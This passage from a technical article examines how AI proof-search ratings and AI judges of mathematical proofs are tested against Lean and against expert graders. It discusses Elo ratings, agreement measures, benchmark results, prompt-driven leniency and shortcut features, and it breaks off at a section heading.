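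In another test, the full agent ran with one prover instead of ten and did worse than the basic agent, which continues from its own last sketch. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that drawing sketches from the pool helps only when it coordinates several provers. A direct test of the ratings would compare two runs of the full agent, one as designed and one with the ratings shuffled among the sketches, with everything else unchanged.

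A later study, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), adds a stronger basic agent to the comparison. The agent is a simple loop in which one model edits a Lean file, searches Mathlib, tests fragments of proof, and summarizes what it has learned whenever a checker rejects its work. It has no pool of sketches, no raters and no AlphaProof. The team tested it on six of the nine Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Nexus uses for its provers.

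On five of the six problems, a single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $121 per success. The full Nexus agent succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and three attempts by the basic Nexus agent succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191. On the sixth, problem 125, Lean timed out on all 16 of h1's attempts. With that problem included, the full Nexus agent succeeded slightly more often than h1 on single attempts, 71.7% to 68.8%, while three attempts by h1 succeeded 79.7% of the time.

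Moalla and colleagues attribute the timeouts to h1's connection to Lean, so these failures are weak evidence about whether a simple loop could find the proof. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since h1 has search tools that the basic Nexus agent lacks. It does show that on most of these problems, a single prover with better tools did at least as well as the pool, the ratings and AlphaProof combined, for less money. The main remaining evidence for ratings is problem 125, where the full agent succeeded in five of ten runs.

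### What a rating means

Even a perfectly fitted Elo rating measures only how a sketch compares with others in its pool. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rating language models, gives the standard formula, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every sketch's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no rating by itself shows that a proof is correct, or even nearly finished.

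Elo ratings from separate pools are not comparable. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) rates software that turns a language model into an automated researcher, with one pool for systems built on Opus 5 and another for those built on GPT-6. The mean rating in each pool is set to 1500, so the averages would be equal even if every system in one pool were better than every system in the other. Similarly, in Nexus, a sketch rated 1520 on one Erdős problem may be further from a proof than a sketch rated 1400 on another.

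A sketch's rating can also rise when the sketch hasn't changed. Suppose a pool has a mean of 1500 and contains two sketches, rated 1550 and 1450. Two more sketches then join, each rated 200 points below the weaker of the first two. To keep the mean at 1500, the ratings become 1675, 1575, 1375 and 1375, so the leader gains 125 points. Nexus fixes its scale through the prior assumption instead of the mean, but a sketch still gains points there by beating more weak opponents.

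Luck can produce a similar rise. If all the sketches in a pool are equally good and their ratings vary around 1200 with a standard deviation of 50 points, the highest of 10 ratings will be about 1277 on average, and the highest of 100 about 1325. The best rating so far would tend to rise as the search added sketches, even though the sketches were not getting better.

The raters' preferences are another possible cause. A sketch with a clearer explanation or a more novel strategy may win more comparisons even though its hardest gap is no easier to fill than before. Because the provers build on the highest-rated sketches, the pool can shift towards features the raters favour.

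Classic Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, because the program adjusts both sketches' ratings after each one. Suppose two sketches start at 1200, each beats the other once, and a match can move a rating by at most 32 points. The winner of the second match ends about three points ahead, although the two have identical records. Liu and colleagues remove this effect by fitting all the results at once, as does the Plackett-Luce fit in Nexus. Liu and colleagues also estimate how reliable each judge is and give less weight to judges who often disagree with the overall ranking. This reduces the influence of a judge who votes at random, but it would also reduce the influence of a judge who alone noticed a mistake that the others share.

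Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, relies on ratings much more heavily because it has no equivalent of Lean. Language models compare the hypotheses in a tournament, and the resulting Elo ratings guide further work. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that these ratings rose across 203 research goals as the system spent more computing time. They present this as a sign that the hypotheses were improving, but warn that the system rates its own work and that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

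The team tested the link between ratings and quality on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The system wrote several answers to each question and rated them, and answers with higher ratings tended to be correct more often. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings carry some information, at least on questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence for the rising curve, because a model that can pick the right answer to an exam question may still be unable to recognise a good untested hypothesis. Experts also assessed the system's output on 11 research goals and preferred it to that of the other models they compared. This is evidence that the system as a whole produces good output, but the sample is small and the comparison does not test whether a hypothesis rated 1500 is better than one rated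 1400.

A team could test the ratings in a formal proof search more directly, because Lean eventually shows which sketches led to a proof. They could record the ratings early in a search, give provers an equal number of episodes on high-rated and low-rated sketches, and count how many of each the provers finish. The equal split is important because in an ordinary run, the high-rated sketches get most of the work, so they would produce more of the proofs even if the ratings were random.

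## Testing a judge against expert graders

Lean cannot check proofs written in ordinary language, so researchers test a judge of such proofs by comparing its verdicts with those of expert mathematicians. The results vary widely between tests. The best judge agrees with the experts about as often as two experts agree with each other on one set of olympiad proofs, but some strong models accept more than half of the invalid proofs in a university-level set.

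### Setting up a test

A team first has to choose problems of suitable difficulty. If models solve nearly all of them, the test contains few invalid proofs and gives little information about false accepts. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for problems on which about half the proofs would be valid, and added harder competitions when the models did too well. They also used proofs from several models, which matters because a model can judge its own proofs less accurately than those of other models, as three of the four they compared did.

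Experts then grade the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. The 13 graders of the Open Proof Corpus had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They followed written rules on how large an omission a valid proof may contain, and they could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. About one proof in ten went to two graders, to measure how closely experts agree. Finally, the judge reads the same proofs with the grades hidden, and a program compares the two sets of verdicts.

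### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, the rate at which the judge and the experts agree on pass or fail, misleads most when valid proofs are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates are valid, and compare a program that rejects everything with a judge that makes some mistakes of both kinds:

| | Rejects everything | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs passed | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 95 of 95 | 85 of 95 |
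| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |

The useless program has the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on valid and invalid proofs, correctly ranks the imperfect judge above it. So does Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the imperfect judge passed 14 proofs at random, it would agree with the experts on 82.4% of the proofs on average. Its actual agreement of 89% is 6.6 percentage points higher, out of a possible 17.6, which gives a kappa of 0.38. Even so, its precision is low, since only 4 of the 14 proofs it passed were valid.

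Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 AI-written proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were invalid, and GPT-5 passed seven of them, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it passed was wrong.

Judges that give marks from 0 to 7 need other measures. The mean error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark. Bias is the average of the judge's mark minus the experts' mark, so a positive bias means the judge is too generous on average. Mean error has the same weakness as accuracy. If experts give 90 proofs 0 points and 10 proofs 7, a program that always answers 0 has a mean error of only 0.7.

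Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this by comparing the judge's errors with those it would make if its marks were shuffled among the proofs:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the marks) / (mean squared difference after shuffling)

If the experts give four proofs 7, 6, 1 and 0 points, and the judge gives them 7, 7, 3 and 0, the differences are 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the mean squared difference is 5/4, or 1.25. The mean squared difference over every way of pairing the judge's marks with the experts' marks is 18.5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.25/18.5, or about 0.93. A judge that gives every proof the same mark has a kappa of exactly 0, because changing how its marks are paired with the experts' marks makes no difference. Because the differences are squared, one error of four points adds as much to the mean as sixteen errors of one point.

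### Results on olympiad proofs

The Open Proof Corpus is the largest of the main test sets, with 5,062 proofs written by six models for 1,010 competition problems. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid. Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 proofs for testing judges, and GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% by majority vote of five verdicts. Two experts grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. So by 2025, a model could judge whether an olympiad proof was valid about as reliably as a single trained grader.

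Experts' marks are harder to match. Ma and colleagues' ProofBench, which is unrelated to a Lean benchmark of the same name, has 435 solutions to 145 problems from six competitions. Three models wrote the solutions, and five experts marked them from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a solution, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The team's judge, ProofGrader, came within a point of the experts' mark 77.7% of the time, with a mean error of 0.93 points.

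*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to 30 problems. Google's models wrote the solutions while the company was preparing for the 2025 IMO, and roughly equal numbers are correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. Judges had to choose among these four labels without a reference solution. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The lowest mean error was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

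The same researchers found that another of their judges agreed very closely with experts. When both graded the work of 14 models, the judge's average marks for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlations were high partly because this judge had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and partly because averaging reduces random errors. If a judge's marks are typically off by two points in random directions, its average over 30 problems will typically be off by only about 0.4. A judge can therefore rank models well while often misgrading individual proofs. A high correlation can also hide bias, because giving every model one extra point would not change the correlation.

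### Newer models and harder proofs

Grayzel tested five models on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, giving them a reference solution for each problem and asking them to pass any solution that deserved 6 points or more. GPT-OSS-120B was 87.5% accurate, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%, with kappas between 0.65 and 0.72. Rejecting every solution would have been 71.5% accurate. The sample is too small to rank the top models. On all 1,000 solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B, with 87.3% accuracy to 84.2%.

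The results are much worse in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its test set for judges, VerifierBench, has 888 AI-written proofs for problems from sources such as university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The judges had no reference solution. The table compares these results with those from Grayzel's sample of 200, for which the shares are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

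| Judge | Valid passed, IMO-GradingBench | Invalid rejected, IMO-GradingBench | Valid passed, VerifierBench | Invalid rejected, VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 86% | 95% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 82% | 94% | 49% |
| Claude Opus (4.7 on the left, 4.8 on the right) | 93% | 83% | 96% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | not tested | not tested | 79% | 73% |

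Three of the four judges pass nearly every valid proof in VerifierBench but also most of the invalid ones. The fourth, GPT-5.5, catches far more errors but also rejects a fifth of the valid proofs. Labs have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Some of the drop comes from how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They had a smaller model judge each candidate several times and kept those that received conflicting verdicts, which removed the easy cases. The missing reference solutions and more advanced mathematics may also contribute, but the comparison cannot separate these causes. VerifierBench is best read as a test of difficult cases, where a user most needs the judge to be right.

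Kong and colleagues also checked the judges' reasons. A second model compared each explanation with the expert's notes, and its assessments agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of them for reasons that matched the expert's. So about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation, which matters if a system uses the judge's criticisms to revise the proof.

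### The effect of the prompt

The same model can be a lenient or a strict judge depending on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues tried several prompts with a small Qwen model on 204 competition proofs, few of them valid. With a general prompt, the model passed nearly every valid proof, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were valid. With a stricter prompt written for IMO proofs, 58% of the proofs it passed were valid, but it missed 13% of the valid ones.

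That strict prompt did badly in a later study. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on three sets of olympiad proofs without reference solutions. The prompt made the judges reject many valid proofs and cut GPT-5.2's performance by about 27%. They suggest that checking a proof step by step can lead a judge to miss how the overall argument resolves an apparent problem in one step.

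Averaged over all prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. Combining 12 verdicts from eight prompts, and passing a proof only if at least eight verdicts were positive, closed much of the gap. On one test set, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Part of the apparent difference in mathematical ability between judges is therefore a difference in how much they depend on the prompt.

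### Planting errors of known cost

When a test uses proofs written by models, its designers cannot control how serious the errors are. Trojan-Bench, which Ospanov and colleagues built between January and April 2026, instead starts from official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team picked a target grade for each new version and planted errors that should bring the solution down to that grade under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step can lose points in several places, because later steps depend on that step. The team produced 48 flawed solutions, and two annotators checked the grade of each.

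The two experts' marks had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts that well. When the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, the standard methods all stayed below 0.70, which some educational testing guidelines treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

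With only 48 solutions to six problems, the gap between the experts and the best judges is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.53 and 0.76. Planted errors may also differ from the errors that models make on their own. However, the solutions with planted errors share much of their wording and style with correct ones, so a judge gets little help from how they are written.

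Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions automatically. In an audit of 50 such solutions, agreement between the experts' marks and the intended marks had a kappa of 0.78, so the method can produce large test sets with little manual work. However, the resulting test is slightly easier. Models scored about 0.07 higher on 48 solutions with automatically planted errors than on the 48 with errors planted by hand.

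### What reference solutions and marking schemes add

Ma and colleagues measured how a reference solution and a marking scheme each affect the mean error of several judges, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1:

| Material given to the judge | Mean error, o3 | Mean error, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.36 |

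The marking scheme made a bigger difference than the reference solution for both models, and the reference solution alone made almost no difference for DeepSeek-R1. Without either, o3 overrated weak proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues think a judge without this material struggles to tell how much progress a failed proof made.

Some of these gains arise because the marking scheme shows how these particular experts would award points, not because the judge is better at mathematics. Two competent graders can agree on what is wrong with a proof and still give it 2 and 4 points, because partial credit depends on conventions. The experts in this study used the same marking scheme as the judge. When the team gave o3 a different scheme, its marks moved further from the experts', even when the same model had written both schemes from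 the same prompt.

This helps explain why other studies found little or no benefit. Dekoninck and colleagues asked only for a pass-or-fail verdict, which depends less on conventions about partial credit. With a reference solution, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for o3, fell by 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and barely changed for GPT-5. None of these changes was statistically significant. Mahdavi and colleagues also found no significant gain in pass-or-fail judging from adding a marking scheme or a correct proof. Even with a correct proof, GPT-5 still passed flawed proofs of the two hard olympiad problems.

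Grayzel found that cheap models did as well as expensive ones when they had a reference solution, whereas Naik and colleagues found them up to about ten points behind without one. Grayzel concludes that a reference reduces the work the judge has to do. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, prompts and definitions of a valid proof. Grayzel counted a score of 6 as a pass, while Naik and colleagues required a full 7 on two of their three test sets. A direct test would run the same judges on the same proofs with and without the reference, as Dekoninck and colleagues did with older models.

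Extra material helped most models on Trojan-Bench, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts better without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these small models often failed to follow the official solution and made things up instead. There is strong evidence that a marking scheme helps a capable judge award partial credit, but much weaker evidence that a marking scheme or an official solution helps a judge find an error it would otherwise miss.

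### Choosing a mark by arguing for each one

Ospanov and colleagues also built a judge, MABGrader, that makes more use of the marking scheme. Instead of asking a model for a mark directly, the program has it write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defended mark is, from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. Because these ratings vary, the program has to decide which marks to test again. In each round it picks the mark with the highest value of

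average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is how many times the program has already tested that mark, and c was 0.25 in the main experiments. Like the formula AlphaProof Nexus uses to pick sketches, this one favours options that have done well or that the program has seldom tried. The first eight of the 16 rounds test each mark once, and the other eight mostly test the leading candidates.

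The baseline was a majority vote of 16 verdicts using ProofGrader's prompt. MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. Kappa stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four. The average improvement across the four judges was 26.4%, and none reached the experts' 0.76.

The results for Kimi K2.5 show why one measure isn't enough. Its bias fell from +2.2 points to +0.2, so its average mark was nearly right, but its kappa of 0.35 means it still gave many individual solutions the wrong mark. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade a proof of a new theorem.

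### Mistakes in the experts' grades

Experts make mistakes too, which limits what a test can measure. The 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus is easy to misread as the accuracy of the experts' grades, and Mahdavi and colleagues treat it that way. But two graders can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

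(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p of about 5%, so each grader is right about 95% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with about 95% of the grades, and a judge with the same 5% error rate as the experts would agree with about 90%, almost the same as GPT-5's 90.8%. With only 292 proofs, the margin of error is more than three percentage points either way, so the test can barely distinguish a judge as accurate as an individual expert from a perfect one. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for testing strong judges.

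The true error rate may be higher than 5%, because the calculation assumes that graders err independently. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements to errors in the proof that one grader had overlooked. If both graders miss a subtle error, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the calculation counts their agreement as correct. A judge that finds the error is then marked wrong because its verdict differs from theirs.

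Experts agree less on research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, graders marked progress from 0 to 3. When several graders independently marked the same question, their marks were identical in 56.2% of comparisons and differed by at most one point in 89.6%.

Tests of judges on research-level proofs are small. For *LemmaBench* (2026), which takes its problems from recent research papers, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a judge had passed. They found 67% to 83% of them valid, depending on which model wrote the proofs. These figures estimate only precision, because the experts did not review the proofs the judge rejected. With 10 to 20 proofs per model, one changed verdict moves a figure by 5 to 10 percentage points.

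### Shortcuts in the test data

A judge can also score well without following the mathematics. To show this, Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule for the test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus. It passes a proof only if the proof contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

In this data, a proof's topic and formatting help predict whether it is valid. Models often get geometry wrong, so rejecting proofs about triangles is usually correct. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote more valid proofs than the others and tend to separate the sections of a proof with dashes, so proofs with these dashes are more likely to be valid.

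How surprising this is depends on what a judge would score by giving every proof the same verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the test proofs are valid, so rejecting them all would score 64%, and the rule hardly improves on that. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2%, which would put the rule well ahead. Their other experiment, in which they trained a very small neural network on numerical summaries of the text, is more convincing. The network scored 75.3%, well above both baselines and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%, though a network this simple is very unlikely to be checking the arguments.

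The remedy is to balance the test. Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard problems with whole-number answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each, so knowing the topic or the author gives no advantage. They used this set to check a Qwen judge they had trained on the Open Proof Corpus. On a separate set of competition proofs, training had raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 37 to 69. On the balanced set, its precision rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the normal variation between runs. They suspect the judge had mainly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

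### Ranking formal proofs by quality

Experts can also help test another kind of judge, which assesses the quality of proofs already known to be correct. Lean accepts a correct proof however clumsy it is, but Mathlib's maintainers send back contributions that duplicate existing results, follow the wrong conventions or would be hard for others to reuse. As AI systems write more Lean proofs, this reviewing takes more of the maintainers' time.

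Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, tested whether models could help judge proofs. The test uses 218 pairs of Lean proofs from Mathlib's records. Each pair has an early version that reviewers sent back and the later version they accepted. The judge scores each version separately on five qualities, including use of the library, clarity and conventions. It can search Mathlib as it was at the time and is not told that another version exists. It matches the reviewers if it scores the accepted version higher.

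In one example, the early version proved again a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the whole argument with a single line that used the Mathlib result. Every judge found the existing result and marked the early version down in every run.

Six judges matched the reviewers' preference in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 did best and cost $1.39 per pair, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst and cost about $0.03. Two open-weight models reached about 70% at around a tenth of Claude Sonnet 5's cost. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage because Caldwell had used it to select pairs whose versions differed significantly, and it may have picked differences it is good at noticing.

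Individual verdicts are unreliable. When run again on the same pairs, judges reversed between a fifth and nearly half of their verdicts, depending on the judge. When Caldwell tested one change to the system, the difference was statistically significant in one run (p = 0.006) but not in another (p = 0.34), so a single run could have led to either conclusion.

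## Systematic errors that proof judges make

Running a judge several times reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose two judges each pass 30% of invalid proofs. The first has a 30% chance of passing any invalid proof each time it runs. The second always passes the same 30% of them, perhaps those with a certain kind of gap, and always rejects the rest. One verdict per proof isn't enough to distinguish the two judges. With a majority vote of 15 verdicts, the first judge's false accept rate falls to 5%, while the second's stays at 30%.

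Many real errors fall between these extremes, and then the rule for combining verdicts matters:

| Chance that one verdict passes the invalid proof | Chance that a majority of five passes it | Chance that all five pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, a majority vote makes the error more likely. Requiring all five verdicts to be positive still helps there, but a valid proof that passes each verdict 90% of the time would then survive only 59% of the time. In the last row, the only remedy is a different judge, a different prompt or another kind of check. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, because several judges can share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about language models as judges in general.

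### Leniency set by the prompt

Mahdavi and colleagues compared three judge prompts with very different standards on 204 competition proofs. The general prompt asks the judge to check each step but doesn't explain how complete a proof has to be. The prompt from the Open Proof Corpus tells the judge to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and lists small faults to forgive. The strict prompt, from a system built for the IMO, tells the judge to accept a proof only if it justifies every step rigorously, and not to fill any gaps itself.

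| Prompt | Precision, Qwen3-30B | Recall, Qwen3-30B | Precision, GPT-OSS-120B | Recall, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 99.9% | 42% | 95% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 23% | almost 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Strict | 58% | 87% | 94% | 45% |

For every valid proof it passed, the Qwen model passed about 4.5 invalid ones with the general prompt, 3.4 with the Open Proof Corpus prompt and 0.7 with the strict prompt. These figures use a majority vote of five verdicts, so chance errors in single runs do not explain the leniency. A prompt's exact wording seems to matter less than the standard it sets. Two variants of the strict prompt had a precision of 55% and 56%, while five other prompts were between 17% and 24%.

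The strict prompt clearly improved the Qwen model's judgments, but it made GPT-OSS-120B reject more than half of the valid proofs. A judge's error rates therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, so a prompt that works well with one model should be retested with each new model.

### Style taken for substance

Training can also make a judge stricter without making it much better at mathematics. The full results for the Qwen judge that Mahdavi and colleagues trained on the Open Proof Corpus suggest this. The final-answer problems are the balanced set with whole-number answers:

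| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, competition proofs | 23% | 54% |
| Recall, competition proofs | almost 100% | 95% |
| Precision, final-answer problems | 60% | 63% |
| Recall, final-answer problems | 67% | 17% |

Half of the solutions to the final-answer problems have the right answer. Before training, the judge passed roughly 67% of the solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong ones. After training, it passed roughly 17% and 10%. It rejected far more solutions of both kinds but was hardly better at telling them apart.

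According to the team, the judge learned the style of bad proofs and a better threshold for passing a proof. Paying attention to style would help a judge on the competition proofs, because Gemini models wrote most of the valid ones.

Alternatively, training may have mainly taught the judge to be strict, since the same model, untrained but given the strict prompt, got results very close to the trained judge's. Its precision was 58% on the proofs and 65% on the final-answer problems, and its recall on the final-answer problems was 16%.

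The final-answer test may also have been too hard for this model. Two larger models wrote the solutions, and a wrong answer can come from one error in a long calculation. GPT-OSS-120B did much better on this test without extra training, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 50%. Some solutions also reach the right answer by a bad argument, so rejecting them can be correct. This could explain part of the fall in recall, but not why so many of the solutions the judge still accepted had wrong answers. The trained judge's precision varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small improvement, but probably not one as large as the improvement on proofs.

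The results show that the gain on proofs didn't carry over, but they can't distinguish a preference for style from greater strictness. A better test would use valid and invalid proofs written in the same style, such as the solutions with planted errors in Trojan-Bench.

### Errors that survive a majority vote

Stronger judges make systematic errors too. GPT-5 passed 7 of the 48 invalid olympiad proofs, which came from a much weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahdavi and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of five verdicts helped no more than giving the judge a correct solution.

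They publish one of the seven proofs. The problem asks for which positive integers k the sum

C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ

is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. The answer is all even k. The proof correctly rules out odd k, then argues for even k roughly as follows:

1. Take all tables of 0s and 1s with n rows and k columns in which every column has the same number of 1s. There are C(n,i)ᵏ tables with i 1s in each column, so the total number of tables equals the sum.
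2. Place the n rows of a table, in order, around a polygon with n + 1 corners, with a star on the remaining corner. Rotating the polygon moves the star, so the arrangements fall into groups of n + 1. The number of arrangements is therefore divisible by n + 1.
3. Reading the rows clockwise from the star recovers the table. So there are as many arrangements as tables, and the sum is divisible by n + 1.

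The third step is wrong. The star can be on any of the n + 1 corners, so each table gives n + 1 arrangements instead of one. The number of arrangements is therefore n + 1 times the sum, so it is divisible by n + 1 whatever the sum is.

These steps never use the fact that k is even, so a reader can test them on an odd k. With n = 2 and k = 1, there are 4 tables and 12 arrangements, and 3 divides 12 but not 4. The argument would "prove" divisibility in a case that the first half of the proof ruled out. The student's argument about multiples of 3 had a similar flaw.

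GPT-5's verdict describes the construction as "clean" and the counting as "clear", and adds that the conclusion matches the known answer. This suggests that one reason a correct solution may not help is that it can confirm the answer without drawing attention to the faulty step.

A majority vote can also discard a correct verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when a judge evaluates a flawed proof several times, it often finds the mistake at least once, but the other verdicts outvote that one. They had GPT-OSS-120B compare its own verdicts on each proof and choose the best one. On the 204 competition proofs, this raised precision from 46% to 54% and lowered recall from 99% to 91%.

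Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the same study, averaging the scores of several models usually chose proofs no better than those the best single model chose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research showing that juries of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias, but also that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad may be an example of this growing similarity, since judge models from four companies all gave too much credit on the same two problems.

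### Leniency on university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind of leniency and covers university mathematics. It contains 272 problems from ten fields at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof needed a mark of at least 0.9 to pass, and 67.7% passed.

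Seven models then judged the same proofs with two marking schemes for each problem. The expert scheme asks whether the mathematics is correct and allows a proof to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course scheme also penalises advanced theorems that a student would be expected to prove. The table gives the results with the course scheme:

| Judge | False accept rate | False reject rate | Agreement with experts |
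|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 74.9% |

All seven judges passed at least a third of the invalid proofs, and each was more likely to pass an invalid proof than to reject a valid one. The judges were slightly more lenient with the expert scheme, the only one the experts used. With it, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the invalid proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro may have had an advantage because it drafted the marking schemes that the experts then revised.

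A judge's overall pass rate can hide its errors. With the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, which was closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate was. But it passed 39.6% of the invalid proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate.

The gap between judges and experts was widest in combinatorics, where marks from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max were too high by an average of 0.36 and 0.30. In complex analysis, some judges were too harsh, with marks from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 too low by 0.14 and 0.15. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous, and mark down complex analysis proofs for omitting steps that experts consider routine.

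Part of the difference may come from how many bad proofs the models wrote in each field. They wrote many in combinatorics, where two of the five models passed on only 9% and 27% of the problems, so judges had more chances to mark a bad proof too high. In a field where nearly all proofs are valid, most errors can only lower the marks. Some fields also had few problems. Of the 272 problems, the team checked 214 for solutions online, and only six of those were in complex analysis.

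The team also concludes that changing the marking scheme has little effect on a judge's behaviour. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with the expert scheme and 0.67 with the course scheme. Prompts had a large effect on the competition proofs, but the two experiments changed different things. The course scheme mainly restricts which theorems a proof may use, whereas the strict prompt for olympiad proofs lowers the number of gaps a judge will tolerate. The correlation is also a poor test of whether a judge followed the course scheme, because the experts weren't using that scheme.

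Some errors involve undeserved partial credit. When a model failed to produce a proof, its response sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one such response 0.5 and another 0.25. It also gave a proof 0.5 despite correctly explaining why its construction failed. These marks are below the pass mark, so they raise a model's average score but not its pass rate. The judges had to give a mark before their reasons, which may have made such errors more likely, but they made similar errors when they could write a critique first.

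Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges reward proofs that look more mathematical. They measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. Density correlated weakly with the marks from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not clearly with those from GPT-5.2 Pro. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in marks. It could also arise if better proofs contained more formulas, though GPT-5.2 Pro's marks, which track the experts' most closely, show no sign of this.

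These models are no longer the newest, but newer ones also passed many of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench.

### Going along with a false statement

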